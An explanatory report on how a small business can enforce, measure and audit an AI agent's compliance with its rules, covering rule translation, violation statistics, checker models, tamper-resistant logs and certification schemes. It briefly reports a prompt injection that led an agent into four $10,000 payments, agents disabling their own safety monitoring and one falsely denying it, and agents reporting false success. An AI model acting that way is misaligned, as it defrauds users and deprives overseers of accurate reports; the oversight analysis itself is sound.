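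The second version also lets split claims through, because it checks the amount requested, not the total. An exact check permits any action that fits its wording. In one of the AgentDojo banking trials, the user had only asked a question, but planted text led the Llama agent to send four payments of $10,000 to someone the user had paid before. The policy allowed payments to known recipients, so the software let all four through.

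### Controls that the vendor builds

A vendor can spare its customers the work of translating written rules into software checks by offering limits and fixed steps that they set by hand. Kharrat and van Leuken, who manage products for Salesforce's Agentforce, rank the controls on an agent in six levels. At the lowest level, the model chooses among actions using only their descriptions. The second level is written instructions. The third connects the agent to company documents and data, and the fourth lets it store facts, such as an order number, under fixed names. At the fifth, the business attaches conventional programs that do the same thing every time. The sixth is Agent Script, in which the business sets steps and conditions that the model can't skip, such as a login before anything else.

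A prose policy is therefore the second of six levels. Kharrat and van Leuken recommend 5 to 10 instructions and advise against using them to force fixed behaviour. For a very important instruction, they suggest adding words such as "mandatory" or "zero tolerance". These words may help, but a strict rule would still be only softly enforced.

The product's screen layout can also mislead an owner who doesn't program. Each instruction has its own box, but the software sends the instructions to the model as a group, in no particular order. An owner who types "Confirm the customer's identity" in one box and "Then change the booking" in the next has not told the agent to do one before the other. Kharrat and van Leuken recommend putting both steps in the same box or setting the order in Agent Script.

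Rathna, another Salesforce product manager, argues for fixed controls based on the needs of regulated firms. *How Agentforce Achieves 100% Deterministic Rendering for AI Agent UX* explains that a model told always to show a legal disclosure might leave it out once in a hundred conversations. Salesforce solved this by taking the decision away from the model, much as Vivint did with its surveys. The business ties the disclosure to an action, and software displays it whenever the action runs. The 100 percent in the title covers only that step. The model still decides whether to run the action, so an agent that gave the same advice in an ordinary reply might omit the disclosure.

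Controls set by hand are easier for the owner to verify, because someone who types 200 into a "refund limit" field can see the number the software will enforce. But the vendor has already decided what the label means for all its customers. If the field applies to each payment separately, two $150 refunds will pass, and the owner may not find out from the settings page. There will also be no field for a rule the vendor didn't anticipate. A script can cover more cases, but someone has to write it, and the agency has no one who can.

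Other researchers keep the plain-language instructions and formally check the rules translated from them. Yu and colleagues describe a system by Mondl and colleagues that translates an agent's instructions into Cedar, a language Amazon developed for writing access rules. A model drafts the rules, and Cedar's analysis software checks for rules that conflict or have no effect, so that the model can revise them. This can show that the rules are consistent, but not that they match what the owner had in mind.

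### Who can confirm the translation

Yu and colleagues found an error that no consistency test would have caught. A telecom policy required the agent to "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request". The model turned this into a ban on sending a payment request while the bill was overdue, which is the only time one should be sent. The rule passed every structural test because it named a real tool and a workable condition.

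NOMOS stores the original policy sentence next to each rule, which helps explain why the software blocked a call. But the sentence could mislead an owner who is checking the translation. If the code did the opposite of the policy, the owner would still see the policy quoted correctly and would have to read the code to discover the error.

An engineer at the vendor can read the code and see that a rule counts refunds by booking, but doesn't know whether the agency wants that. *PolicyGuide*'s three developers checked their flowcharts against the source policies by hand. They warn that in real use a policy's owners need to review the flowcharts, because a generated one may add restrictions that the policy doesn't contain.

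A format that both lawyers and machines can read might close the gap. Baracaldo, Mello and colleagues (2026) propose one in *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* for rules on what an AI system may write in its replies. Each policy is a text file with labelled lines. For example, a policy for a tourism service covers replies to minors who ask about beer. It lists what a reply cannot contain, such as ways around an age check, and what it may contain, such as the legal drinking age. Other lines set the type of reply and the error the software should raise after a violation.

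Baracaldo and colleagues report that participants in two small trials at IBM found the format intuitive. In the first, five specialists, including legal experts, revised 102 draft policies, and a sixth person with real authority decided which to approve. The group ended with 80, mostly by merging duplicates. In the second, three legal experts wrote a policy from scratch, copying the file into Word to edit it. Both groups largely ignored the fields that specify how the software should react, which the researchers suggest developers could fill in later.

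The format is readable partly because its main entries are free text, but this leaves the hardest step undone. A model still has to judge whether a reply breaks an entry, which is soft enforcement. The format also covers replies but not tool calls, so it can't help enforce the refund limit.

Software could also translate the finished rule back into plain language. The owner of the travel agency might read: "The agent cannot do anything, including ask a manager, once a customer has requested more than $200, unless an approval already exists." The owner can object to that without knowing how to program. The translation has to come from the code alone, because a model that also sees the owner's original sentence may paraphrase that instead, leaving the mistake hidden. Fixed templates would be safer than a model, but they tend to produce stiff text that an owner with thirty rules may stop reading.

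Example cases ask less of the owner, who only has to decide what should happen in each one. Software can then run the cases through the check and compare the answers. For the two versions of the refund rule, six cases might come out as follows:

| Case | Owner's decision | Sound check | Faulty translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $180 refund, nothing paid before | Pay | Pays | Pays |
| $900 refund, customer claims that a manager agreed | Don't pay yet | Blocks | Blocks |
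| $900 refund, manager has approved $900 | Pay | Pays | Pays |
| Agent asks a manager to approve $900 | Allow | Allows | Blocks |
| $150 refund, $150 already paid on the booking | Don't pay yet | Blocks | Pays |
| $900 refund, approval on record without an amount | Don't pay yet | Blocks | Pays |

An owner would think of the top three cases first, and the faulty translation gets all three right. To come up with the others, someone has to consider how the agent obtains approval or how a customer might get around the limit. A model could suggest such cases, as ToolGuard does when it tests its own code, but Yu and colleagues point out that such testing covers only what the examples cover. The owner still has to supply the right answers, because a model that misread the rule might misjudge the cases in the same way.

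A business with an agent already in service can test rules against real cases in its transcripts. Yu and colleagues replayed recorded conversations against each new rule and counted how often it would have blocked tool calls in conversations that ended well. The overdue-bill rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests, which made the error obvious. The method is inexpensive and doesn't require anyone to read code. But it flags a rule only if the rule blocks at least 90 percent of such calls to a tool, and it didn't flag the mistake about cabin upgrades. Counting blocked calls also doesn't reveal a clause that the translation left out.

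The most practical arrangement for the agency would be for a vendor to supply the awkward cases and the replay, and for the owner to decide what the answers should be. The owner has to decide because the meaning of the $200 rule depends on how the agency wants to run its business. To take over the vendor's part, the owner would need to know which tools the agent has.

### Rules that stay inexact

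Software can apply a rule exactly only if it can get exact facts. The check on the refund limit reads an amount and an approval from records. Many other rules depend on what somebody meant, and a program that has to work this out from a conversation may be consistent and still wrong. In one of the AgentDojo trials, a rule allowed the agent to change something only if the user had asked for a change. The software tested this by looking for certain verbs, such as "update" or "pay". It blocked a request to "add an event" because "add" wasn't on the list.

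The airline policy similarly requires the agent to list the details of a change before the customer says yes. Yu and colleagues left this requirement out of their measurements because a program can't check whether the agent has listed the details properly. A reviewing model can judge this, but it will sometimes be wrong. The agency could also redesign the step so that software displays the booking details with a button to confirm. A program could then check the rule exactly, because the customer consents by clicking, but the conversation would be less natural.

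This kind of redesign will not make the hardship rule exact. The owner could define hardship as a layoff notice or a hospital letter dated within the past three months, and software could then check that someone had recorded such a document. But that would be a different rule, one that would turn away a customer whose hours had been cut in half and help a wealthy customer who had spent a night in hospital. The owner would gain consistency but lose some of the fairness the rule was meant to provide.

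Hard checks can still limit the damage from a poor judgement. The agency could let the agent decide hardship cases by itself for credits of up to $100 and require a person for larger ones. A reviewing model could flag refusals to customers who mention illness or unemployment, and the owner could read those conversations first.

When software enforces one rule and another remains a written instruction, the enforced rule also takes precedence whenever the two conflict. Once software enforces the $200 limit, a customer in hardship who is due $350 has to wait for a manager every time. The owner may accept that, keep a manager on call, or set a higher limit for documented hardship.

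## Measuring whether an agent follows its rules

Software can enforce the agency's refund limit exactly, but the identity rule may depend partly on a model's judgement, and the hardship rule depends on it almost entirely. For rules like these, the owner needs to estimate the violation rate, which is the share of conversations in which the agent breaks the rule. The owner can do this without engineering, by counting test conversations, samples of real ones, and entries in the vendor's log and the agency's own records.

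### What the owner can count

In a test conversation, someone at the agency poses as a customer with a made-up booking and compares the outcome with what the rule requires. Tests can cover rare situations, such as a customer who lies about a manager's approval. But they cover only what the tester thought of, and real customers do things testers don't anticipate. A sample of real transcripts avoids this problem, though it may contain hardly any of the situations that worry the owner.

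For some rules, the records make sampling unnecessary. To check the refund limit, the owner can download every refund from the payment account into a spreadsheet, add them up by booking, and look for totals above $200 without a matching approval. This catches every breach on record, including claims split into several smaller refunds.

To check the identity rule in the same way, the owner needs a vendor's log with the time and result of each identity check. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) defines coverage as the share of required checks that ran before their deadline. If the agent changed 5,000 bookings last year and completed an identity check before 4,900 of those changes, coverage was 98 percent. Coverage doesn't measure whether the checks were done correctly, so it would include one in which the agent accepted the wrong date of birth. The owner should also calculate coverage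 separately for each kind of check, because thousands of easy checks can keep the overall figure high even if another kind never runs.

No payment record or log entry can establish whether the agent was fair to a customer in hardship. Somebody has to read the conversations.

### How much a clean result proves

Suppose the owner reads 300 randomly chosen conversations and finds no violations. If the agent broke the rule in 1 percent of conversations, the chance that all 300 would be clean is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 percent. At any higher violation rate, the chance would be smaller. The 95 percent upper bound on the violation rate is therefore about 1 percent. For n clean conversations, the bound is about 3/n, a shortcut called the rule of three.

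| Conversations read, all clean | Upper bound on violation rate | Violations still possible in 50,000 conversations | Reading time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | About 5,000 | 1 hour |
| 300 | 1% | 500 | 10 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50 | 100 hours |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but the sample can't establish that. One violation among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6 percent, and three would raise it to about 2.6 percent. These figures come from an exact calculation, the Clopper–Pearson bound, which *READY or Not* (2026) also uses to decide whether an enterprise agent is fit for deployment. There, the bound covers only the cases the agent handles alone, and the success rate of the people who handle the rest is assumed, with no margin of error.

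Even a large random sample can be a weak test of a rule that applies to few conversations. If a tenth of the agency's conversations involve a booking change, a random sample of 300 will include about 30 of them. If none of those 30 breaks the identity rule, the agent could still be breaking it in up to 10 percent of booking changes, or 500 a year. If all 300 conversations were drawn from those with a booking change and none broke the rule, the upper bound would fall to 1 percent, or 50 a year, with the same ten hours of reading.

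The formula assumes that the tests are independent, that they come from real use, and that the system hasn't changed. Three hundred rewordings of one refund request are closer to one test than to 300, because an agent that handles the first correctly will probably handle the others correctly. Tests the owner invents may leave out customers who switch between languages or paste in a hotel's entire email. Results from March don't apply to a product the vendor changed in June.

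The reader also has to notice every violation, which is hard. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, had two people independently label 80 conversations with an agent that takes food and drink orders. One found defects in 15 conversations and the other in 9, with 8 in common. If the agency's reader spots only 60 percent of violations and finds none in 300 transcripts, the violation rate could still be about 1.7 percent.

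### Succeeding every time

An agent that is right 99 percent of the time will still make mistakes often if it has enough conversations. Researchers measure this kind of reliability with pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all k repeated trials. If each trial independently has a 99 percent chance of success, the chance of 100 successes in a row is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. The agency has about 137 conversations a day, so such an agent would get through only about one day in four without a failure.

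According to *Beyond pass@1* (2026), the measure first appeared in τ-bench, the 2024 predecessor of τ²-bench. GPT-4o completed 61 percent of τ-bench's retail tasks in a single attempt, but it completed only 25 percent of them eight times out of eight.

A similar-looking measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k trials succeeds. The two can give very different results from the same data. Suppose the owner sends the agent the same $900 refund request ten times, and it handles nine of them correctly. With c successes in n runs, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* gives these estimates:

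```
pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)
pass@k = 1 - C(n - c, k) / C(n, k)
```

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. With one failure in ten runs, pass@5 is 100 percent because any five runs include a success. Pass^5 is 50 percent because only half of the possible sets of five avoid the failed run. Pass@k suits work where someone can throw away the bad attempts, such as drafting slogans. The agent gets only one attempt at a customer's refund request, so an owner comparing vendors should ask for pass^k.

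The ten runs also have to start from the same state. If a $150 test refund stays on the booking, the total changes and the next run will test a different case.

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran models 20 times on each of 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a booking or processing a refund. A trial counted as a success only if the records ended up correct, with no unwanted changes. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5 percent of trials and completed 47.5 percent of the tasks all 20 times. For Kimi K3, an open model, the figures were 57.4 and 17.6 percent.

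Opus 5's failures were concentrated in certain tasks. It completed nearly half the tasks all 20 times and succeeded in about 36 percent of its trials on the others. If it had been equally likely to fail on every task, it would have completed only about 0.03 percent of them all 20 times. An agent that is 99 percent reliable overall may likewise fail one customer in a hundred at random, or it may fail every customer who booked through one airline. The owner will therefore learn more from testing 100 different cases than from testing one case 100 times.

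Li and colleagues classified 96 percent of Opus 5's failures as tool problems, such as not recovering from an unsuccessful lookup, rather than rule violations. A business may therefore learn little about violations from a vendor's pass^k score unless the vendor counts them separately.

### Having a model check the conversations

A business might have a second model check 10,000 transcripts because reading them would take about 333 hours, but when violations are rare, most of the model's flags can be wrong. Suppose 1 percent of the conversations break a rule. A model that catches 90 percent of violations and wrongly flags 5 percent of clean conversations will flag 90 of the 100 violations and 495 of the 9,900 clean conversations. Only 90 of its 585 flags, or about 15 percent, are real violations.

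Such a checker is still useful for finding violations. Someone can review the 585 flagged conversations in under 20 hours and find 90 violations, while 585 conversations chosen at random would contain about six. But an owner who treated every flag as a violation would report a violation rate of 5.85 percent, nearly six times the true rate.

If both error rates are known, the owner can correct the estimate with the Rogan–Gladen formula, which comes from medical screening. It subtracts the false-alarm rate from the share of conversations flagged, then divides by the difference between the catch rate and the false-alarm rate:

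```
(0.0585 - 0.05) / (0.90 - 0.05) = 0.01
```

The result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If that rate were 4 percent instead of 5, the same 585 flags would imply a violation rate of 2.2 percent, and at 5.5 percent they would imply 0.4 percent.

Studies from 2026 that compared checkers with human labels or known answers found very different error rates:

| Checker and material | Violations caught | Flags that were correct |
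|---|---|---|
| Model judging four written policies (*PROBE*) | 90% | 24% |
| Model looking for confidentiality breaches (*Remembering More, Risking More*) | 98% | 39% |
| Same model looking for unauthorised actions | 86% | 68% |
| GPT-5.4 on real insurance calls (Pitis and colleagues) | 86% | 60% |
| Small trained checker on the same calls | 75% | 82% |
| Committee of three leading models (*Verifiable Agent Insurance*) | 1 of 5 | 1 of 3 |

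The model in *PROBE* (2026) marked 77 percent of cases as violations, while the human reviewers marked 20 percent. The reviewers disagreed with each other on only one case in 208, so unclear policies don't explain the false alarms. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) attributes many of its false alarms to the checker being too restrictive, reporting leaks that hadn't happened, or confusing references to the same person or organisation.

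An owner should ask a vendor what share of violations its checker catches, not how often it agrees with people, because when violations are rare, a checker can agree with people most of the time without catching any. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), a committee of Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 agreed with the human reviewers on 24 of 30 runs. Only five runs contained violations, so a checker that never flagged anything would have agreed with the reviewers on 25. Five violations are too few to estimate how many the committee would miss in general.

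*Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (Pitis, Alamdari and colleagues, November 2026) introduced a small model that checks many written rules at once. Someone first turns each rule into yes-or-no questions, such as "Did the agent use emojis?", and the model answers each one with yes, no or not applicable. It can answer 1,000 questions about a conversation in under two seconds on a single high-end chip, so speed is no longer much of an obstacle, though accuracy still is.

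On 50 real calls about insurance benefits, the model marked 19 percent of violations as compliant, usually with high confidence, so having a person review only the uncertain verdicts helps little. When Pitis and colleagues simulated a review of the least certain 30 percent of calls, the share of bad calls caught rose only from 84.7 to 87.4 percent. They recommend such checkers for monitoring and for referring cases to people, but not as the only means of enforcing rules.

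The model also needed about 2,000 training examples of similar calls, which a travel agency is unlikely to have. Without them, it scored about as well as a checker that answered yes to everything.

Violations made up 19 percent of the answers in the insurance test. They should be much rarer at the agency, so a smaller share of the flags would be correct. If the error rates stayed the same and 1 percent of 10,000 conversations contained violations, GPT-5.4 would flag about 1,400 conversations, 86 of them correctly. The small model would flag about 450, 75 of them correctly.

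A checker can also detect a problem without the business finding out. In the ordering system that Zhang and colleagues studied, a model that scored conversations wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220. Of these, 114 described problems with the shopping cart or with confirming the order. The model could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The system's overall pass-or-fail result depended only on crashes, missing replies and a few fixed tests, and it showed no failures.

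In one batch of 100 conversations, human reviewers confirmed 23 defects, and the pass-or-fail result caught none of them. The test conversations included more difficult situations than usual, so the gap may be smaller in ordinary use. But no formula can recover the true defect rate when a checker reports zero. An owner who sees "0 failures" on a vendor's dashboard should ask what the software counts as a failure.

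The agency can measure a checker's accuracy on its own rules. The 300 transcripts somebody has already read will give a fair estimate of the false-alarm rate, but they will contain too few violations to estimate the catch rate. The owner therefore needs to add some, for instance by editing 50 transcripts so that the agent skips the identity check. Even if the checker catches all 50, it could still miss up to about 6 percent of such violations, by the rule of three. It may miss a larger share of real violations, which are likely to be less obvious.

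### What a log must hold to settle a dispute

A low violation rate doesn't settle a dispute about one refund. Suppose the agency's agent refunded a customer $900. The customer says a manager approved it, the manager denies it, and the vendor insists that its software worked.

Even if every party has accurate records, those records may not resolve a dispute over what an agent did. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, gives the example of a shopper who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and then learns that the agent has ordered one. The agent's provider has the instruction, the retailer has the order, and the payment service has the charge, but none of these records connects the charge to the instruction. As part of the remedy, Luitel proposes giving each task a reference number that every company involved stores with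 its own records.

For the $900 refund, a useful log would hold the following:

| Entry | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Full text and version of the rules in force, including the vendor's instructions | Was the limit $200 that day, and did another instruction conflict with it? |
| Versions of the model, the vendor's software and the tools | Was this the system that the agency had tested? |
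| Everything the model received, including messages, documents and tool results | Did a false claim or a hotel's email influence the agent? |
| The tool call the model produced, and the action the software then carried out | Did the mistake come from the model or from the software? |
| Each check that ran, and its result | Did a check miss the refund, or did none run? |
| Each approval, with the person, time, booking and amount | Did a manager approve $900, or only $90? |
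| A reference number shared with the payment record | Which conversation led to this payment? |

*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes separate log entries for the action the model requested and the action that ran, since the two can differ. Kaptein and colleagues recommend recording the policy version at every step, so that a reviewer can judge each decision by the rules in force at the time. Recording the version matters at an agency where the owner can change a rule by editing a text box, with no record of the old wording.

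Researchers disagree about whether to keep the model's written reasoning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* advises developers to log it, including the plans the agent rejected. *Agent Flight Recorder* leaves it out because its form varies between models, it may contain private or proprietary material, and some developers' contracts may forbid storing it. The written reasoning is probably unnecessary in the refund dispute, where the agency needs to know what the agent received, what it did, and who approved the payment.

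The log must also be hard to alter. A common method is a hash chain, in which each entry includes a short code computed from the entry before it. An outside party who holds a copy of a later code can then detect a change to an old entry. But a hash chain cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers left entries out of an agent's log or added made-up ones. A hash chain on the log caught none of the 28 changes, while a separate log kept outside the agent's software caught all of them.

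Reliably checking whether the agent followed its rules therefore requires a second record that neither the agent nor the people running it can write to. The agency already has one for refunds, because its payment company lists every payment. For approvals, a record that only a manager's login can write to serves the same purpose. The agent's own log is not enough, because a line in it shows only that the agent's software recorded a confirmation.

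Zhao also explains why compliance is easier to disprove than to prove. If the approval record is known to be complete, one $900 refund without an approval disproves the claim that managers approved every large refund in March. Proving the claim requires matching every large refund that month to an approval. If part of the approval record is missing, the correct verdict is "undecidable", and the agency should report the lost record as a separate problem. Even a complete record can't show whether managers understood what they were approving.

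A log this detailed will contain customers' names, travel plans and perhaps medical reasons for cancelling. Kaptein and colleagues suggest restricting access to the text of conversations more tightly than access to the record of checks and decisions. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends showing affected people only the action that involved them, the reason given for it, who is responsible, and how to seek a remedy.

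Asking the agent what happened is a poor substitute for a log, because the agent writes its answer only when asked. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents running on its models had weakened internal safety monitoring during their tasks and that one later falsely denied it (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). Confessions need as much caution as denials, because an accusation from a customer or owner can influence what the model writes. Innocent errors are also common. Li and colleagues found agents that updated the wrong record and then reported success.

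An agent that can edit its own log could remove evidence against itself, whether because of an attack or by mistake. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), the cybersecurity centre at NIST, the US standards institute, has called for logs that agents can't tamper with.

### When an update makes the results obsolete

If the vendor moves the agency's agent to a new model on 1 June, 300 conversations without a violation in May no longer put an upper bound on the agent's violation rate. The new model may well follow the rules better, but the May results can't show that. The same applies if the vendor changes its own instructions, tools or conversation summaries.

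*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard format for test evidence. Each set of results has an expiry date and a list of changes that would void it sooner. The list would normally include the removal of an important control, and any new model or surrounding software that could alter the tested behaviour. Where many agents run on one platform, a material change to the platform voids all the agents' results that depend on it. The proposal is a working draft written for banks, but a travel agency that buys its agent from a large vendor also needs to know when its test results no longer apply.

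If the log includes version numbers, the owner can use it to detect an unannounced update. Otherwise, the owner can only look for changes in behaviour by rerunning a fixed set of test cases at regular intervals.

A small set of test conversations usually reveals large changes. If a new model mishandles half of all split claims, five test conversations about them will include at least one failure about 97 percent of the time. Small changes are much harder to detect. A rise in the violation rate from 1 to 2 percent would mean 500 more violations a year at the agency, but the owner would need about 2,300 conversations with each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it with a standard statistical test.

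Many retests will therefore give no clear answer. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for retesting agents after a change, adds a third verdict, "inconclusive", to pass and fail. In one example, an agent has to succeed at least 85 percent of the time. After 50 trials, its true success rate could plausibly be as low as 78.9 percent, so the test can't confirm that the agent meets the standard. The owner can then run more trials, or keep a person in charge of the affected actions until there is enough evidence.

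A change notice gives the owner time to do this before customers are affected. Whether it is required by law or contract or sent voluntarily, a useful notice states the date, which component is changing, and how the vendor expects the agent's behavior to change. It also comes with access for the owner to the new version before the switch.

Version pinning goes further by keeping the agent on a named version of the model until the agency agrees to switch. The owner can then test the new version while the old one keeps serving customers. But pinning the model doesn't freeze the vendor's instructions, tools or summaries, so the vendor would have to pin those as well for earlier tests to remain valid. While pinned, the agency would also miss any improvements, including security fixes. Model developers eventually retire old versions, so the owner can delay retesting but not avoid it.

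Some vendors will neither announce model updates nor let customers pin a version. Hsu and colleagues mention an alternative that would work here, in which test results expire after a fixed number of days unless someone renews them with new evidence. The agency could rerun 40 fixed cases every month and read 300 new transcripts every quarter, which would take about 40 hours of reading a year. A silent update could still go unnoticed for weeks, but the owner would no longer rely on a test from the previous year.

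## Independent audits and public claims of compliance

Customers and business partners can't see the agency's test results or logs, so they have to trust what the agency tells them or what an auditor has confirmed. Suppose the agency promises on its website that "our AI agent follows strict company policies". This could mean any of four claims, which need very different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What an auditor can do now |
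|---|---|---|
| We have a policy for our agent | The dated text, and proof that the vendor's software sends it to the model | Compare the text with the agent's settings |
| We manage AI by a recognised process | Named responsibilities, risk assessments, and records of reviews and incidents | Certify the process against a published standard |
| Our agent passed these tests on this date | The test cases, pass mark and results, and the versions of the model, instructions and tools | Run or repeat the tests and report the results |
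| Our agent obeys our policy | A definition of a breach for every rule, and complete records or a large enough sample of real conversations | Give an opinion on some rules for a past period |

Most readers of the website will assume the agent obeys the policy, but the agency may have evidence only that the policy exists. Vivint had a clear rule about surveys, and its agent still skipped some. A firm can also follow a recognised process and have every risk assessment signed, yet still run an agent that pays $900 refunds.

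An auditor could examine a specific claim, such as that a business's agent kept to the refund limit from March to May. The claim "our agent obeys our policy" is too broad to certify as it stands, because it has no dates, covers every rule and extends to conversations that haven't happened yet.

### What makes a rule auditable

Accountants call this kind of work attestation, in which an independent practitioner signs an opinion on whether a claim meets stated criteria. The most thorough form is an examination. The Center for Audit Quality (CAQ, 2022), a US auditing group, says it gives "a high but not absolute level of assurance", the same level as an audit of financial statements. A review is less thorough and gives limited assurance.

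Linford & Co, a US accounting firm, describes every audit as an evaluation of some subject against criteria. Before taking on the work, the practitioner has to decide whether the criteria are suitable. Under the attestation standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), suitable criteria have four attributes:

- **Relevant:** they bear on the subject of the claim.
- **Objective:** they are free from bias.
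- **Measurable:** they allow reasonably consistent measurement, in numbers or in words.
- **Complete:** they leave out nothing that could reasonably be expected to affect the decisions of the report's readers.

The international standard, ISAE 3000, has a similar list that adds understandability. The AICPA based its text on this standard, according to Journal of Accountancy. Readers must also have access to the criteria, so the agency couldn't publish an opinion that its agent "complies with our internal policy" and keep the policy secret. It could, however, give the report privately to a partner who has a copy of the policy.

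None of the agency's three rules meets this standard as written. They could be rewritten as follows, for a claim about the period from 1 March to 31 May:

| Rule | Auditable criterion | What the criterion leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Never refund more than $200 without a manager's approval | Before any refund, credit or voucher took a booking's total above $200, a manager's login had recorded an approval for at least the new total | Whether the manager thought about the request |
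| Confirm the customer's identity before changing a booking | Before each change, the customer entered a code that the software had sent to the email address on that booking | Whether the person reading the email was the traveller |
| Be fair to customers in hardship | Whenever a customer mentioned job loss, serious illness or bereavement, the agent offered to pass the case to a manager, and a manager replied within two working days | Whether the reply was fair, and every other kind of hardship |

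The refund rule loses very little if the agency gives the auditor its records of credits and vouchers as well as payments. The identity rule loses more, because a stranger with access to the traveller's inbox would pass the check.

The hardship rule cannot be measured objectively because fairness is a matter of judgement. The new criterion measures access to a manager instead. But an agent could score 100 percent even if it offered that access curtly and the manager refused everyone. The agency could then honestly claim that customers who report hardship hear from a manager within two days, but not that its agent is fair.

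Even the new wording needs testing. The owner could give two people the same 50 transcripts and ask each, separately, whether the customer mentioned serious illness. If they disagree on ten of them, an auditor would also have trouble applying the term, and the agency should define it more precisely.

Completeness matters because the business writes its own policy. An owner could get a clean opinion more easily by deleting the hardship rule, so the auditor has to ask whether customers would want to know about the omission. The agency also needs to agree in advance how serious a breach must be to count, because an examination tests whether a claim holds "in all material respects" (CAQ). One $210 refund among thousands might not be material, but a stranger cancelling a family's flights probably would be.

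### SOC 2, ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1

A firm of twelve people is unlikely to commission an audit of its own agent. It is more likely to see a certificate or report that its vendor already has, usually one of three kinds.

| | SOC 2 | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it examines | A service company's controls over its systems and customers' data | An organisation's system for managing AI | A particular agent and the controls around it |
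| Who examines it | An independent accounting firm | An accredited certification body | An auditor accredited by AIUC for the controls; AIUC for the tests |
| How often | Usually every year; a Type II report covers a period of months | A two-stage audit every three years, with annual checks between | Every year, with tests at least every three months |
| Does it test the agent's behaviour? | Not normally | No, though it covers how the organisation manages such testing | Yes |
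| Who pays | The company under examination | The organisation under examination | The company seeking the certificate |

A SOC 2 audit follows the AICPA's attestation rules, so it produces a signed opinion, while an ISO/IEC 42001 audit leads to a certificate. The Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* explains that the auditor first reviews the management system's documents and design, then how well it works in practice. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* describes a newer standard that sets rules on certifiers' competence and conflicts of interest. The travel agency can learn something useful about its vendor from either audit, but neither would normally show whether an agent keeps to a $200 limit.

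AIUC-1 comes much closer. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that also sells insurance for AI agents, launched it in 2025. In July 2026, AIUC filed its *Response to Consultation* with the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The filing illustrates the audit with the example of an unauthorised refund. The auditor checks that the agent's tools and transactions are limited and that its tool calls are recorded. A tester then tries to make the agent take actions it shouldn't. Requiring a person's approval before sensitive actions is optional, so an agent could earn the certificate without it.

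If the agency's vendor held this certificate, the tests would have covered the agent as the vendor had set it up, which may not have included the agency's three rules. AIUC told the Board that a provider's certificate doesn't by itself show that a customer has configured the agent properly, and that certification doesn't guarantee safety or transfer accountability. It also says a firm should reassess its agent after certain changes, including changes to the system prompt, so any edit to the agency's rules would call for a reassessment.

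The scheme's commercial ties have drawn criticism. Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, notes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the vendor picks its own auditor and decides which agent to certify, while AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance that goes with it. Zeltser compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them.

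AIUC also helps vendors fix gaps before its tests, according to Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026). Schellman, the first accredited auditor, says it acts only as an independent assessor and has no conflict of interest. That may well be true of its own audit, but it doesn't make AIUC's tests independent. AIUC's early investors include a founder of Anthropic, according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*, and Anthropic develops models that run many agents.

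AIUC's founders answer that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC would bear the losses on certified agents. This is a serious argument for rules whose breach leads to a claim, such as a limit on refunds, though its strength depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears itself. The argument is much weaker for the hardship rule. An unfair refusal will rarely cause an insured loss, so an insurer has little reason to test for unfair refusals.

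Public bodies have been slower to produce a standard for agents. NIST has started an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which AIUC cites in its filing. But NIST's existing AI risk framework is guidance and, as Zeltser points out, offers no direct route to a certificate.

### New York's compulsory bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

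The law's central measure, the impact ratio, is exact. In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the impact ratio for women is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The law's rules are precise enough that *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) derived a set of audit criteria from them.

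Few employers published audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both.

The rest may not have broken the law, because the law covers a tool only if it largely decides the outcome, for instance by counting for more than any other factor. Each employer judges for itself whether its tool meets that test. Two firms could use identical software and only one would need an audit. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer broke the law or never had to follow it.

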